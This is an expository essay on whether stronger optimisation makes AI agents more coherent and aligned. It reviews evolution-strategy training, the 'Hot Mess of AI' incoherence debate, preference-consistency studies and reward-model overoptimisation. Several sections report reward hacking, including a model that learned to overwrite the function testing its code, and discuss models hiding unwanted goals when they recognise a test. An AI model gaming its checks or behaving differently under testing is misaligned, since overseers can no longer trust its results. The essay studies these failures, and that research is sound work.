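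*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve simulated organisms. In one, creatures that were meant to evolve to move fast became tall towers that gained speed by falling over. In another, a researcher tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant separately and eliminated any that copied too quickly. The organisms evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs and to copy quickly otherwise.

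These organisms exploited gaps between what the researchers measured and what they wanted, much as agents do under reinforcement learning. Such exploits therefore don't depend on gradient-based training. They can arise whenever a selection process has a fixed scoring rule and an environment with loopholes. However, the collection consists of surprising stories, so it can't show how often this happens or whether it is more common in evolution than in reinforcement learning.

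Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, using language models. Evolution strategies make many copies of a model, add small random changes to the parameters of each, and score the results. The update is

new parameters = old parameters + α × average of (score × random change)

where the scores are relative to the group's average and α sets the size of the step. Changes that led to high scores pull the model towards them, and changes that led to low scores push it away. Reinforcement learning instead varies what the model writes and makes the successful answers more likely.

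On a puzzle that requires combining numbers to reach a target, evolution strategies with only 30 copies of the model per round produced more accurate models than standard reinforcement learning. Rewarding short answers sometimes led reinforcement learning to produce short nonsense unless a penalty for straying from the original model was added. Evolution strategies avoided this without the penalty. A plausible reason is that the method favours regions of parameter space where many slightly different models do well, and a fragile trick may fail in most of them.

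This is good evidence that the selection process can affect what a model learns, even with the same starting model and reward. It's weaker evidence about natural selection, because the copies didn't compete for food or mates and pre-training had already given the model most of its abilities. Fewer exploits also don't prove that a model pursues a goal more consistently.

A fair test could start with identical untrained networks in one simulated world with food, predators, rivals and changing seasons. An evolutionary algorithm would train some of the networks and reinforcement learning would train the others, using the same measure of success. Researchers would have to decide whether to give both methods equal computation, equal numbers of lives or equal information from the scores, since each choice would result in different amounts of training. They could avoid part of this problem by comparing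 agents that had reached the same level of performance.

The people scoring the agents shouldn't know the reward. They would have to infer each agent's goal from one set of trials and predict its behaviour in another, as biologists do with animals. They should score every agent with and without access to variables such as hunger and nearby predators, which would show how much of the apparent inconsistency came from the scorers not seeing those variables. Making one food worthless would then test whether each agent still worked for it, and moving the agents to an unfamiliar world would test whether they kept the same goals.

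Voudouris and colleagues suggest including real animals in part of the experiment by giving them access to the Animal-AI tasks through touchscreens, joysticks, virtual reality or physical copies of the arena. The researchers would need to record how hungry each animal was, give it time to learn the controls, and let the artificial agents keep learning for as long as the animals did.

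## Whether larger and more capable models act more coherently

Comparing language models with each other avoids many of the problems of comparing them with animals. Developers often release the same design in several sizes, so researchers can give every size the same questions and see whether the larger models behave more consistently. Larger models contradict themselves less when stating preferences, but their mistakes on the hardest questions seem, if anything, to vary more from one attempt to the next.

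### Splitting error into bias and variance

Alexander Hägele and colleagues, in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. Their main measure is

error-incoherence = variance / error

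with both quantities added up over all the tasks. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time. A score of 1 means that its average answer is right and all its error comes from scatter.

Suppose a weak model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 25%. A strong model has an error of 0.02, of which 0.018 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 90%. The strong model scores as far more incoherent, although its answers vary less than a fifth as much. Hägele and colleagues accept this because they want to know what kind of mistakes a model makes, separately from how many it makes.

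The formula has an odd consequence for coding tasks, where the score comes from unit tests, small automatic checks that a program works. If a model passes one check in a fraction m of its attempts, then

error = 1 − m

bias² = (1 − m)²

variance = m(1 − m)

For a single check, error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals the pass rate m. A model that improves from passing half the time to passing 90% of the time therefore goes from 50% to 90% "incoherent". With many checks, error-incoherence also depends on how the passes are spread across them. A model that passes each of ten checks half the time has an error-incoherence of 50%, while one that always passes five and always fails the other five has an error-incoherence of 0.

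### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

The experiments took place in summer 2025 and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Newer models are now more capable than all of these. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 real software problems (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. The researchers picked one safety question, about being disconnected, for its unusually high variance. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to it on almost every attempt.

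When Hägele and colleagues sorted the tasks by how long the models reasoned or how many actions they took, error-incoherence rose with length. Difficulty might explain this, since harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The attempts with more reasoning had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were similarly accurate. The number of actions had the same effect on the software problems.

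Even this comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer when an attempt is already going badly. Raising the models' reasoning budgets, which lets them think for longer, improved accuracy. It also slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt therefore seems to be a warning sign, but giving a model more time to think doesn't generally make its errors less consistent.

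The rise in error-incoherence with length is a real finding, and the researchers call it their most robust. One reader commenting on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* called it trivial, since models obviously make more mistakes on harder tasks. But a mistake that a model repeats every time counts as bias, so harder tasks could just as well have produced more consistent errors. For a single coding check, lower pass rates would even reduce error-incoherence.

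### What changes with size

The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. As Qwen3 models got larger, they became more accurate on every group of general-knowledge questions. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models departed from it on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

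Error-incoherence can rise with model size even when the larger models' answers vary less. Suppose that on hard questions a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, and a large one has 0.10 and 0.15. The large model has half the error and less variance, but its error-incoherence is 60% instead of 40%. This is roughly what happened with Qwen3, where bias fell with size at a similar rate on all the questions, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

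### Networks that learn to walk downhill

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser. They wanted to know whether a network learns the right goal before or after it learns to pursue a goal reliably. The goal was the lowest point of the function

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

This describes a bowl in four dimensions with its lowest point at b. The matrix A makes the bowl curve 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes the bottom awkward to find. A conventional program took fixed-length steps downhill from 20,000 starting points, and networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to predict each step. The networks then ran on their own for 2,048 steps.

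Larger networks did better, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so their error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it over long sequences. If this held for powerful AI, it would be good news, because the usual fear is that a system will become very good at pursuing goals before it has the right one.

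The critique objects that the small networks' bias came from lack of ability. A network that gets stuck halfway down the bowl isn't trying to go somewhere else, so the improvement in larger networks is not evidence about how an AI acquires goals.

There are two further reasons for caution. The networks chose their steps without randomness, so variance here means variation across different starting points, not across repeated attempts at the same task. Also, a program that takes steps of fixed length keeps overshooting the minimum, so even a perfect imitation of it would have some error left, nearly all of it variance. It is unclear how much this affected networks of the sizes tested, but it makes the trend a poor basis for extrapolation.

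### Errors that more attempts can and can't remove

If a model averages its answers over E independent attempts, then

error = bias² + variance / E

Averaging nine attempts reduces the weak model's error from 0.40 to 0.31 and the strong model's from 0.02 to 0.004. Error-incoherence therefore helps predict how much repeated attempts will help. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect with o4-mini on the science questions, averaging up to 32 answers. The method is much less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because actions such as deleting a database can't be averaged.

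Averaging does nothing about bias, which Hägele and colleagues divide into

bias = bias from training + bias from specification

The training part is the model's average departure from the objective it trained on. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had this kind of bias, since the reward was for reaching it. The specification part is the gap between the training objective and what the designers wanted. For example, a company might want accurate answers but reward the ones that users like.

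In an invented case, a model has a training bias of 0.3, a specification bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.16. Its bias² is 0.4², or 0.16, the same as its variance, so its error-incoherence is 50%. A more capable successor has the same specification bias, but no training bias and a variance of 0.002. Its error falls from 0.32 to 0.012, and its error-incoherence falls to 17%. Most of the successor's remaining error is consistent, and comes from its developers rewarding the wrong thing.

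Hägele and colleagues share this worry. They expect the specification part to dominate as capability grows if developers specify the objective badly. They believe it was negligible in their own tasks, where the answer key or the unit tests defined success. Their results are therefore evidence about how models fail at tasks with a known right answer, not about what happens when the training objective itself is wrong.

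### The dispute over the measure

The critique mainly objects that error-incoherence can be very high in a nearly perfect model. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth, and asks why anyone should find that model's "incoherence" reassuring. By the same measure, a rock or a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent.

The author also thought the paper's summary emphasised the wrong results, because in most experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly on the hardest. A reader who defended the paper replied that the relationship was unclear in several experiments, and the author softened some of the wording. Larger models generally seem more consistent, except on the hardest questions.

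Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Language models are dynamical systems, in which each state leads to the next by some rule, and almost none of the possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. The critique includes a reply written by the language model Claude Opus 4.5, which is that almost none of them produce grammatical English either. This reply is convincing because training is a directed search for useful systems, so their rarity among all possible systems shows very little.

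The harder disagreement is about deception. A model that hid an unwanted goal during testing would look friendly apart from a few scattered mistakes, so its error-incoherence would be high. The paper's defender argued that a very capable system with the wrong goal should usually fail in a consistent direction, as the CoinRun agents did, so inconsistent failures would count slightly against the idea that models become competent before they acquire the right goals. But the defender also called the results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI. The argument also applies only to models that aren't hiding their goals.

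One of the researchers agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. He also said they hadn't studied two other kinds of coherence, which are how few errors a model makes and whether its errors within a single attempt are related. The second is important for safety because a model that pursued one unwanted goal throughout one attempt and a different one throughout the next would look inconsistent across attempts, but could do a lot of damage in either.

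The researchers then replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in much of the paper. In their revised blog post on *The Hot Mess of AI*, they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. They originally claimed that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence", but now claim only that it doesn't imply more coherent errors. The revised paper's abstract still suggests that future AIs are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, a stronger claim than the experiments justify.

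### Preferences that rarely go in circles

Other research looks at whether a model's preferences fit together, rather than at its mistakes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose which of two outcomes they preferred. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, since models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

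They then looked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce these in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest model.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices, giving each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

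P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If the average utilities are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the better outcome 76% of the time. These predictions became more accurate for larger models, so their choices looked more like the product of a single ranking.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, and they more consistently valued intermediate steps by where those steps were likely to lead. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

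Not every trend was towards the textbook ideal. When choosing between money now and money later, larger models fitted a hyperbolic curve better, as people often do:

value = amount / (1 + k × months of delay)

An agent that values money this way can make plans it will later abandon. If k is 0.1, $1,080 next month is worth $982 to it, so it takes $1,000 today instead. Offered the same choice a year ahead, it values $1,000 in twelve months at $455 and $1,080 in thirteen months at $470, so it plans to wait for the $1,080, but when the year is up it will take the $1,000.

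A model's ranking can be consistent and still be morally objectionable. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Whether this is worrying depends partly on whether such rankings affect what a model does.

### Rankings that don't motivate

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering models outcomes they had ranked highly. They first fitted a utility function to the choices of seven models in four areas, and it predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome, such as saving a number of people or animals, if the entry won.

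Each model did the same task when offered an outcome it ranked highly and when offered one it ranked low. Three other language models judged the results without seeing the offers. The table shows how often the judges preferred the version named in each column, excluding ties. If the offer made no difference, the figure would be about 50%.

| Task | High-ranked outcome, not low-ranked | Urged to make an effort | Called "world-class", not "skilled" | Harmful outcome, not none |
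|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 50.2% | 84.0% | 74.4% | 40.8% |
| Grant abstracts | 53.8% | 80.6% | 60.8% | 29.9% |
| Incident reports | 52.7% | 80.7% | 55.1% | 46.9% |
| Translation | 47.9% | 61.8% | 54.4% | 44.4% |
| Average | 51.2% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 40.5% |

The models could clearly do better work, because it improved in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task when they were urged to try. Offering them outcomes they had ranked highly made no reliable difference in any of the 28. Larger gaps between the outcomes didn't help either, and neither did letting the models reason first, which Zhou and Ackerman tried with the essays.

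One possible explanation is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. But they wrote worse entries when the offered outcome was harmful, so they weren't ignoring the offer altogether. Training to avoid harm could explain this even if the models had no general desire for good outcomes. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking from a questionnaire doesn't necessarily work as an incentive. It doesn't show that models have no goals, and Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models of the time.

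Preferences may instead affect which tasks a model picks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models by having them choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. More capable models were more inclined to pick the shorter version of a task when it was dull, such as sorting words, than when it was creative.

More capable models also had fewer circular preferences when choosing between questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). Some of this trend came from weaker models that tended to choose the option in a particular position. Because the researchers randomised the positions, this habit made the models' choices look random and created circular preferences. Without the six models most biased towards a position, the correlation was −0.60. When models chose between professional tasks, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25,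 which could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because choosing by position is incoherent whatever the reason. This is reasonable, but it means that part of the gain in coherence may just be that more capable models have stopped favouring option A.

### Consistent order, inconsistent amounts

Models can rank options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models' rankings were almost never circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). But changing the order of the options, or adding a third option that was worse in every way, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Hummingbirds reacted similarly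 to a poor third flower. These shifts change which option a model chooses only when two options are nearly equal. The models had to answer with a single token, so the result may not apply when they can reason first.

Larger inconsistencies appear when the answers are in dollars. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of what a customer wanted and asked for the most the customer would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. Separately, they asked how much one offer's price would have to change to make it exactly as good as another.

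Suppose two flights each cost $250, and the model answers that a traveller would pay up to $300 for one and $380 for the other. The price of the better flight could then rise by $80 before the traveller stopped preferring it. If the model answers $40 when asked directly how much that price could rise, no single set of values fits all three answers.

Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance in 42–88% of comparisons and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2–12.5%. Even the best-fitting values left typical errors of 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19–45% for hotels. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were among the most consistent on hotels, but the open model GPT-OSS 120B did better than both on flights. Ford and colleagues tested judgements about another person's preferences and had no human comparison, so their results are better evidence of the models'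 reliability as advisers than of any goals the models have.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated the preferences that would best explain models' choices in four areas of medical diagnosis. Many models were fairly coherent, but they were often poor at describing these preferences or at adopting ones a user specified. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as "only moderate internal coherence".

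These weaknesses may shrink, because developers don't rely on scale alone. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues point out in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) that developers also train models to keep a stable character and to behave the same way when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes. They expect longer tasks to add to the pressure to be consistent, although they acknowledge that current models' personas still drift during long conversations.

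### Longer tasks

One reader of the critique called the Hot Mess paper's premise ridiculous, given how keen AI companies are to do well on a benchmark of longer and longer tasks. The benchmark comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2025, METR reported that the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and that this task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newer models can complete much longer tasks.

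A simple model shows why this matters. If a task has n steps, and an agent gets each step right with probability p and can't correct its mistakes, then

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 69-step task about half the time, and one that gets 99.9% right will complete a 693-step task about as often. To complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate, an agent must therefore make about a tenth as many uncorrected mistakes per step. Real agents also notice and repair some errors, but they must still keep their actions directed at the task for longer.

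This is compatible with high error-incoherence. On a 100-step task, the 99% agent succeeds in 37% of attempts and the 99.9% agent in 90%. If a single check at the end decides success, these success rates are also the agents' error-incoherence scores. The better agent is more reliable, but its rare failures are less predictable.

METR's measure doesn't show how consistent a model's failures are. A model that succeeds half the time on each of ten tasks gets the same success rate as one that always completes five of them and always fails the other five. Like any measure of success, METR's also can't separate coherence from ability.

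Another reader of the critique distinguished "absolute coherence", the ability to make many actions work together, from "relative coherence", how well an agent coordinates its parts compared with how well it could. Google can do far more than it could with ten employees, but more of its projects probably work against each other. The growth in task length is strong evidence that AI systems are gaining absolute coherence. The scientists who ranked animals, institutions and models in 2023 were probably judging something closer to relative coherence, which could fall while absolute coherence rises.

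### Harm without coherence

The writer Gwern Branwen argues that even if capable agents were less coherent, this wouldn't make them safe. In a reply to Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay, he imagines an amoeba that applies the same reasoning to people. The amoeba concludes that humans are unlikely to be a danger to amoebas, because humans pursue muddled and changing goals while amoebas behave very consistently, but a person then kills it by pouring bleach down the drain.

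One agent can harm another without being the more coherent of the two. People, for example, destroy amoebas without knowing they are there.

Incoherence could still make a powerful agent less dangerous than its power alone would suggest. Gwern replies that this is hard to turn into an estimate of risk, because someone would have to show how quickly incoherence grows compared with power, and that existing estimates of power don't already account for it. For instance, an estimate based on what an AI system has achieved already includes the effect of its incoherence.

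In Sohl-Dickstein's formula, effective capability is total capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently. If an agent applies 80% of its capability coherently and its capability then grows a hundredfold, that fraction would have to fall to 0.8% to cancel the gain. None of the experiments on language models suggests a fall nearly that steep. Developers also have strong reasons to prevent one, since customers pay for finished work.

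Random mistakes also do more harm when the model making them has more power. The strong model in the earlier example has a twentieth of the weak model's error. If harm is proportional to error multiplied by what is at stake, and people trust the strong model with decisions that have a thousand times as much at stake, its errors will do fifty times as much harm as the weak model's.

Incoherence could still reduce some dangers, particularly those that require an AI to stick to a hidden plan. Suppose a plan needs 100 separate sessions, and the model has a 90% chance of pursuing the same unwanted goal in each one. The chance that it does so in all 100 is about 1 in 38,000. But a model that left itself notes, or that could resume the plan after a lapse, would have much better odds.

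Inconsistent misbehaviour is also easier to catch. If a model misbehaves at random in 1% of attempts, testers who run 300 attempts have a 95% chance of seeing it. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass all 300. To rely on either advantage, developers would need to know how consistently a model pursues unintended goals, and its consistency on exam questions is weak evidence of that.

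## Whether optimisation strength and alignment are the same thing

Even a perfectly consistent agent may pursue a goal that its designers never wanted. There is a simple argument that stronger optimisation will fix this too. Training moves an agent towards outcomes that rank high on some objective, and stronger training moves it closer. An agent that reliably brings about the highest-ranked outcomes is aligned with that objective. So optimising harder and aligning better would be the same thing.

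The argument works for a game like chess, where the designers want the program to win, reward it for winning, and care about nothing else in the game. Training the program harder makes it better at what they want.

Optimisation strength and alignment are not, in general, the same thing. Optimisation strength is an amount measured against one objective, while alignment is a relation between the objective an agent pursues and the one its designers intend. If the sign of a chess program's evaluation is reversed, the program is as strong an optimiser as before by its own objective, but it now plays to lose. Nobody could detect this misalignment from the program's strength without also knowing what the program was for.

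A chatbot's answer, like a route through the maze, can score very differently on two objectives. It might score 10 bits of optimisation on users' approval but only 0.4 bits on accuracy, if three quarters of all possible answers would be at least as accurate.

### Two gaps

Training involves three objectives: what the designers intend, what they write down as a reward, and what the agent learns to pursue. The specification gap is the difference between the intended and written objectives, and the learning gap is the difference between the written and learned ones. These gaps correspond to the two parts of bias that Hägele and colleagues distinguished.

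Hubinger and colleagues' cleaning robots show why the difference matters. Suppose developers want a clean floor and train four robots in houses without plants, where all four clean well. They then put each robot in a house with a potted plant, where digging in the pot fills the robot's dust bag but spills some soil.

| Robot | Rewarded for | Learned to seek | With a potted plant | After more training, with plants |
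|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A clean floor | A clean floor | Leaves the soil alone | Still leaves it alone |
| B | Dust collected | Dust collected | Digs up the soil | Still digs it up |
| C | A clean floor | Dust collected | Digs up the soil | Learns to leave it alone |
| D | Dust collected | A clean floor | Leaves the soil alone | Learns to dig it up |

Robots B and C behave identically but need different fixes. Better training can correct C, but B has already learned exactly what its reward teaches, so only a different reward will help. Robot D behaves well by luck, because its two gaps cancel out, and better training would make its behaviour worse.

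So stronger optimisation can at best close the learning gap, and it doesn't always do that, as CoinRun showed. Where the reward is wrong, closing the gap does harm.

In *Steering RL Training*, an experiment from December 2025, training quickly moved a small language model closer to its written objective and further from the intended one. Researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B for solving programming problems, but the model could also get the reward by overwriting the function that tested its answers. In every run it learned to do this within about 80 to 100 training steps, and it then cheated 79% of the time in evaluation.

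A specification gap doesn't always have this effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training runs in which models learned very slowly, if at all, to exploit a faulty checker unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits. One likely reason for the difference is how easily a model finds the exploit by chance. If so, a flawed reward may look harmless under weak optimisation and become harmful when a stronger search finds the flaw.

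### Choosing the best of n answers

Language-model developers often can't write down what they want, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Its score is a proxy for people's real preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of optimising more strongly against such a proxy.

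Measuring this with people would have required a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels.

The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a question, the proxy scores them all, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. To put this on a common scale, the researchers used the divergence between the new distribution of answers, π, and the starting model's distribution, π₀:

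divergence = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new distribution favours answers that the starting model would rarely give. For best-of-n sampling there is a simple formula:

divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that

true reward = d(a − bd)

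where the starting model's average reward is 0, and a and b depend on the proxy. The constant a determines how quickly the true reward rises at first, and b how quickly the proxy's flaws catch up. The table uses the round numbers a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Number of answers (n) | Divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
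| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The true reward peaks when n is about 148. Increasing n from there to 22,000 doubles the optimisation of the proxy by Yudkowsky's measure, from about 7 bits to about 14, but lowers the true reward by a quarter. Choosing the best of 22,000 answers is hardly better than choosing the best of six.

Gao and colleagues chose their formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000, which is good evidence that it can predict results outside the data used to choose it. The last row of the table is an extrapolation far beyond the tested range.

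### Why the true reward falls

A proxy with random errors would not by itself produce this fall. Suppose that each proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, that both follow a normal distribution, and that all scores are measured from the average. Then

expected true reward = proxy score × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true reward and N is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true reward of 2, and one with a score of 6 has an expected true reward of 3. Half of the apparent improvement is an illusion, but the other half is real, and more optimisation always helps.

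In the experiments, the true reward eventually fell. The errors must therefore have been worse than this kind of noise, either because extreme errors were more common than in a normal distribution or because the proxy systematically scored some bad answers too highly. The identity argument holds fairly well when the reward has ordinary noise, but fails when a search can find the errors.

Making the proxy reward model larger or training it on more data delayed over-optimisation and led to higher true rewards, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model made little difference to over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation, but the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. This is mildly reassuring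 about more capable models, though both of these are tiny by current standards.

Reinforcement learning against the same kind of proxy followed a slightly different formula, with its own constants:

true reward = d(a − b ln d)

Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the true reward and to damage it. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using divergence to compare how much different methods optimise. A model can change in many ways that don't affect the reward, and a tiny, well-targeted change can have a large effect. When they compared the methods by proxy score instead, the results were much more similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in true reward.

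### What later work has changed

Some newer methods adjust the language model directly, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of a separate reward model. They can still over-optimise, because the preference data are a stand-in for what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward. Discouraging long answers, which often win approval without being better, did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

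Optimising a proxy less strongly can give better results. Soft best-of-n sampling usually picks a high-scoring answer, but not always the highest-scoring one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that it can beat ordinary best-of-n sampling when the proxy is vulnerable to over-optimisation. This could not happen if optimisation strength and alignment were the same thing.

The most important addition concerns data. Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons help, but not by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on how much the true reward can improve:

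gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, K is the divergence the developers allow, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), further optimisation can't raise the limit, because the data contain no more information about which answers are good.

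If σ is 1 and pM, roughly the number of relevant comparisons, is 1,000, the limit on the gain rises to 3.9 when K reaches 7.6 and then stops rising. With a million relevant comparisons, it stops at 5.4, when K reaches 14.5. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the maximum by only 38%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the humans and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted pattern explained 97–99% of the variation in their results. Their theory assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models generalise from one answer to another, so the predicted ceiling should be treated as approximate. But Aouad and colleagues sensibly advise developers to decide how hard to optimise based on how much they know about what people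 want.

The same paper cites a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues. Apart from trivial cases, a proxy is safe to optimise without limit only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. This is a precise version of the condition the identity argument needs, and few real rewards are likely to meet it.

### Did natural selection align humans?

People have drawn opposite lessons from human evolution. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) quotes the pessimistic one, from Nate Soares. Soares argues that apes ate and mated out of instinct, since they couldn't reason about genetic fitness. Humans can reason about it, yet they didn't start eating and mating for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms. On this view, an enormous amount of selection for fitness failed to make humans pursue it, and this became obvious once they were clever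 enough to separate sex from reproduction.

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI safety, replies that fitness was never the target. He imagines someone who breeds moths for their light colour. In one generation, the gene variant for light wings goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the variant for dark wings goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favours light moths, but it would be odd to say that she was breeding for fitness, because the moths with whatever trait she chose would be the fittest.

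In nature the favoured trait also keeps changing. Soot from factories made dark moths harder for birds to spot in English cities, and cleaner air later gave the advantage back to light ones. Sotala thinks selection likewise gave humans many separate desires, including for sex, for children and for looking after them. Most people still have these desires. In one 2022 study he cites, only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted them. Foragers also limited family size long before modern contraception. If training an AI to care about people is like selecting humans to care about their children, the example of human evolution is mildly encouraging.

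A critic of Sotala's argument pointed out that the breeder chooses a colour first, whereas in nature a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. The changing targets have survival and reproduction in common, so it is reasonable to treat these as the objective. This seems right, and it weakens the analogy with breeding. In reply, Sotala accepted that a drive can persist after its consequences have changed, as the taste for sugar has, but rejected the stronger claim that human behaviour now bears almost no resemblance to what selection favoured.

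Cannell accepts fitness as the objective but argues that critics should measure it for the species rather than for individuals, because individuals often fail to reproduce and selection depends on such failures. By his estimate, humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. If intelligence regularly made species lose interest in reproducing, he would also expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations that died out.

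His critics object that selection increases a gene's share of the population, not the number of its copies as such. Their example is a gene that helps its carriers but harms everyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that carriers always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but that everyone's offspring fall by up to 30% as the gene spreads. The gene will take over. By then, each individual will leave an average of 1.1 × 0.7, or 0.77, offspring instead of one, so the species will be dying out, shrinking by 23% per generation, even though selection has worked as usual.

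Cannell answers that groups with such genes lose out to groups without them. His critics think this is a weak force compared with selection within a species. They also accuse him of picking an extreme result of the process and then calling it the goal.

The disagreement is partly about whether to test for optimisation or alignment. Cannell's test measures optimisation, meaning how well an outcome scores on an objective. It doesn't compare people's own goals with that objective, as a test of alignment would. Humans could pass his test while their goals happened to produce descendants, then fail it when technology meant that pursuing those goals no longer did.

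A species also spreads its risk over many individuals. Cannell accepts that his comparison fails if the first sufficiently capable AI suddenly takes over the world, a case he likens to one medieval person taking over the world by magic. He estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the result would still do reasonably well by fitness, and calls this a high risk of disaster. But he expects many AIs with different flaws, whose errors would largely cancel out. His optimism therefore depends on that expectation at least as much as on the comparison with evolution, and flaws that all the AIs shared wouldn't cancel out.

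### How often current models cheat

Modern language models learn partly from tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of software tests. In these tasks, the specification gap shows up as reward hacking, where a model passes the check without doing the task. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of public tests that includes one for reward hacking.

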